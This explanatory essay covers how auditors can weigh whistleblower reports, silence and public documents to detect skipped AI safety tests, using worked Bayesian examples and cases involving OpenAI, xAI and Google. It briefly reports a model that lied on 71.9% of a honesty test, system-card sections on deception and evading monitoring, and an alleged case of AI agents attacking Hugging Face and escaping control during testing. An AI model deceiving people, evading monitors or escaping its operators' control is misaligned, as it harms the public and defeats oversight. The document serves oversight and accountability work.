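General resignation statements are much weaker evidence. People who leave over a weak process or the company's strategy may do so whether or not anyone skipped a test. Suppose such a statement follows 20% of releases with a bypass and 10% of clean ones:

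P(B | statement) = 0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.010 / 0.105 ≈ 10%

Silence can be evidence too, if people had a real opportunity to report. With the original figures, staff say nothing after 70% of bypasses and 98% of clean releases:

P(B | silence) = 0.70 × 0.05 / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.035 / 0.966 ≈ 3.6%

An empty hotline barely lowers the chance of a bypass from 5%, so it gives a company very little evidence that no review was bypassed. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

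| Assumption | Chance of a bypass after a specific report | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 44% | 3.6% |
| 1% of releases have a bypass | 13% | 0.7% |
| 20% of releases have a bypass | 79% | 15% |
| 5% of clean releases lead to a mistaken report | 24% | 3.7% |
| Staff report 80% of bypasses | 68% | 1.1% |
| Fear halves all reports, right and wrong | 44% | 4.3% |

The same report is more believable at a careless company than at a careful one. But an auditor's opinion of the company may already be based on earlier reports, and it would be a mistake to count those twice. If fear discourages accurate and mistaken reports equally, the reports that do arrive are as credible as before, but a lack of reports is less reassuring.

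Checking the records can change these figures more than the report did. Suppose the auditor finds dates in the wrong order in 90% of cases where a report like the one about L4 is right, and in 5% of cases where it is wrong. Finding such dates would raise the chance of a bypass from 44% to about 93%, and finding none would lower it to about 8%.

The 5% may be too low, because an odd-looking date might itself prompt a mistaken report. If dates looked wrong in 30% of mistaken cases, finding such dates would raise the chance that the tip is right to only about 70%. The auditor therefore has to convert the time zones and read the test plan before treating a date as confirmation.

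### Thirteen signatures are not thirteen witnesses

Two first-hand reports are far better than one if the witnesses are independent. Here that means that one person's decision to report doesn't make the other's more or less likely, apart from the effect of the bypass itself. With the original figures, the chance of two such reports is 0.30 × 0.30 after a bypass and 0.02 × 0.02 after a clean release:

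P(B | two independent reports) = 0.09 × 0.05 / (0.09 × 0.05 + 0.0004 × 0.95) ≈ 92%

But colleagues talk to each other, so their reports may not be independent. Suppose the tester reports L4 and then persuades a friend on the same team to send a report too. The friend mostly trusts the tester, so might agree in 60% of cases if there was a bypass and in 40% if there wasn't. The second report then raises the chance of a bypass from 44% to only about 54%. If the friend would have agreed whether or not there was a bypass, the second report adds nothing.

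Open letters are an extreme example of statements that aren't independent, because the signers agree on a single text. An auditor should treat the right-to-warn letter, which has thirteen signatures, as one piece of evidence about the subjects it covers. If each signature were instead counted as an independent statement, twice as likely after a bypass as after a clean release, the thirteen together would be 2¹³, or 8,192, times as likely after a bypass. That would raise the estimated chance of a bypass from 5% to more than 99%, which is absurd because the signers never mentioned a skipped test.

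Linked departures have the same weakness. If three testers resign together, two may have left only because the third did. The auditor should ask each person separately how they learned of the problem and when they decided to leave. Accounts that trace back to the same conversation count as one. This may be true of the accounts from two former OpenAI employees who described the GPT-4 test in India.

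Shared mistakes suggest that two accounts aren't independent. If two people give the same wrong date for the approval of L4, one probably got it from the other. Their accounts are more convincing when they disagree about small things but each includes a detail that the other person couldn't have known and that the log confirms.

### Why honest people report bypasses that didn't happen

Most mistaken reports could be honest. A tester who reports a missing test may not know that it was waived. A company could prevent many false alarms by letting everyone who works on a release see its waivers in the register of exceptions.

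Partial knowledge causes similar trouble. An engineer who sees a test end early may not know that another team ran the remaining sessions on a different system. The source of the L4 report was right that testing was unfinished but didn't know about the executive's condition. Asking what the source saw and what they inferred usually separates the reliable part of a report from the guesswork.

Some reports are really disagreements about policy. A biologist who thinks five days of testing is dangerously short may report a five-day test as cut short, even though the rules require only five days. The biologist may well be right about the danger, so the auditor should pass the concern to whoever sets the rules instead of just closing the case.

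People with a grievance may also exaggerate, or pick out the one late test on a release that went well, but their motive doesn't affect the accuracy of a log entry they point to. Complicity is harder to deal with. Beri and Baker found that 20 to 33% of the whistleblowers in their sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. Such people often know exactly what happened but have a reason to play down their own role, so the auditor should check that part of their account against the records with particular care.

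Neither their sample nor the ACFE survey shows how often reports are false, because both leave out tips that were never confirmed. The 2% in the calculation above is therefore the figure that most needs real data. A company could estimate its own rate by counting how many clean releases led to a report that investigators later refuted.

### Why witnesses stay silent

The reasons for silence are better documented. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine what would happen if an outside body checked whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. They warn that staff may self-censor by withholding or altering what they tell the reviewers. Much of their evidence comes from other industries, but anyone at Larkfield would recognize the pressures they describe.

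Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation from colleagues as well as managers, or because they believe that speaking up won't change anything. More than 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worried about retaliation but reported anyway.

Other reasons not to report are financial. Staff may not want to risk their pay. Homewood and colleagues also cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Everyone who owns shares in an AI company would lose something if a scandal delayed its stock market listing, so coworkers might discourage a report even if no manager did.

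Loyalty can have the same effect without money at stake. The L4 testers may like the executive, think the conditional approval was sensible and see no reason to cause trouble over two hours. Homewood and colleagues describe cultures with a "code of silence", in which employees agree, openly or tacitly, to keep compliance problems to themselves. If four loyal friends had settled on the same answer beforehand, interviewing them separately would not help much, but checking the log would.

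The law can also discourage people from speaking openly. Staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may not know what they are allowed to tell a reviewer. They may also worry that an honest answer will hurt the company in court, since proof that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence.

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow, all of which are inexpensive and would probably help. They also suggest financial bonuses for compliance, which seem riskier. A bonus for a year without bypasses would give a whole team a reason to hide a late test, which is the problem they warn about. A bonus for reporting bypasses promptly would be safer.

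Employees sometimes tell outside reviewers things they have kept from senior management, but how much this helps depends on the kind of review. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues outline, reviewers look only at how the company says it governs itself, using sources such as public documents and organisation charts. Such a review would almost certainly miss the late L4 test. A more ambitious review adds internal reports and staff interviews, which might lead reviewers to the testers. Only the most comprehensive includes technical records such as monitoring systems, where reviewers could find the times directly.

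Reviewers can also be wrong in the company's favour. They may want to keep a large client, particularly if they sell it other services such as model evaluations. A clean review from such a firm should reassure a board less than one from a firm that sells the company nothing else.

### What outsiders can find in public documents

Outsiders find some failures without an insider's help by comparing what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, specialises in this. Forlini (2026) reported on September 14, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The alleged violations involved the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

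The dispute is about the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May, which describes risk tiers one to three for the dangers a model may pose. The Midas Project says OpenAI has not published a tier for any of the three models. The group is most concerned about loss of control, the risk that people can't reliably direct a model or shut it down, because OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it.

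OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This reply does not show whether anyone at OpenAI assigned the tiers.

The framework's wording partly supports the company. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and sets no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation. It promises to record its results in a model report and to publish "details of these assessments" at launch, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also has long sections on deception and on whether the model can evade monitoring, both relevant to loss of control. The lack of a published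 tier therefore doesn't prove a breach, but it is a fair reason to ask for an explanation.

Outsiders can't tell whether staff assigned the tiers and left them out of the system card, or never assigned them. Leaving them out would be a dispute about publication, but never assigning them could mean that staff skipped a required step. An employee who had worked on the model report could say in one sentence which happened. An auditor inside OpenAI could check whether the GPT-6 Astra report contains a tier dated before September 3, when the system card came out.

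Earlier disputes stalled on similar questions. In February 2026, the Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, needed extra safeguards because OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack abilities as High. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The two sides agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what the rule meant, so neither needed a witness.

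In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's own account of several such cases. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Anyone could find this by comparing the two numbers, which were both public.

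A case involving Google is closer to Larkfield's. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, Google had pointed to tests of an earlier version, as Larkfield did with L3. An engineer at Google would know which model Deep Think used, but the Midas Project inferred it from the scores and the timing, and a higher score could also come from giving the same model more time to reason.

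The table compares what the two methods can reach.

| Type of failure | Outsiders reading public documents | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| A promised result is missing from the published report | Can find it on the day of release | Can explain whether staff did the work |
| A published score breaks a published limit | Can find it and prove the numbers | May add the reason for the release |
| Nobody ran a required test, but the public report implies that someone did | Can at most suspect it | The testers would know |
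| Executives approved a release before a test ended | Can't find it unless the company publishes both dates | Anyone who saw both events would know |
| Someone without authority overruled a bad result in a meeting | Can't find it | Only those present, and people they told, would know |
| Staff broke an internal rule that the company never published | Can't find it | Staff who know the rule could report it |

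Reading public documents puts nobody's job at risk, involves no source to protect, and lets anyone repeat the comparison. Outsiders may also know a company's promises better than its own staff do. An engineer who has never read the Frontier Governance Framework would have no reason to notice that a tier was missing. But this method is limited by what the company publishes, and a company can avoid such accusations by promising or publishing less.

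Even investigators with legal powers can struggle to get beyond public material. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, an insider who could name the policy OpenAI broke and the file that proves it would help the state request the right document.

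Neither method is much use when staff carry out every step but judge the results too generously. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If it had, the files would still contain a completed test and a valid approval, and the people involved might believe they had judged the model fairly. An auditor could give the same test results to a second team that doesn't know what the first concluded, then compare their conclusions.
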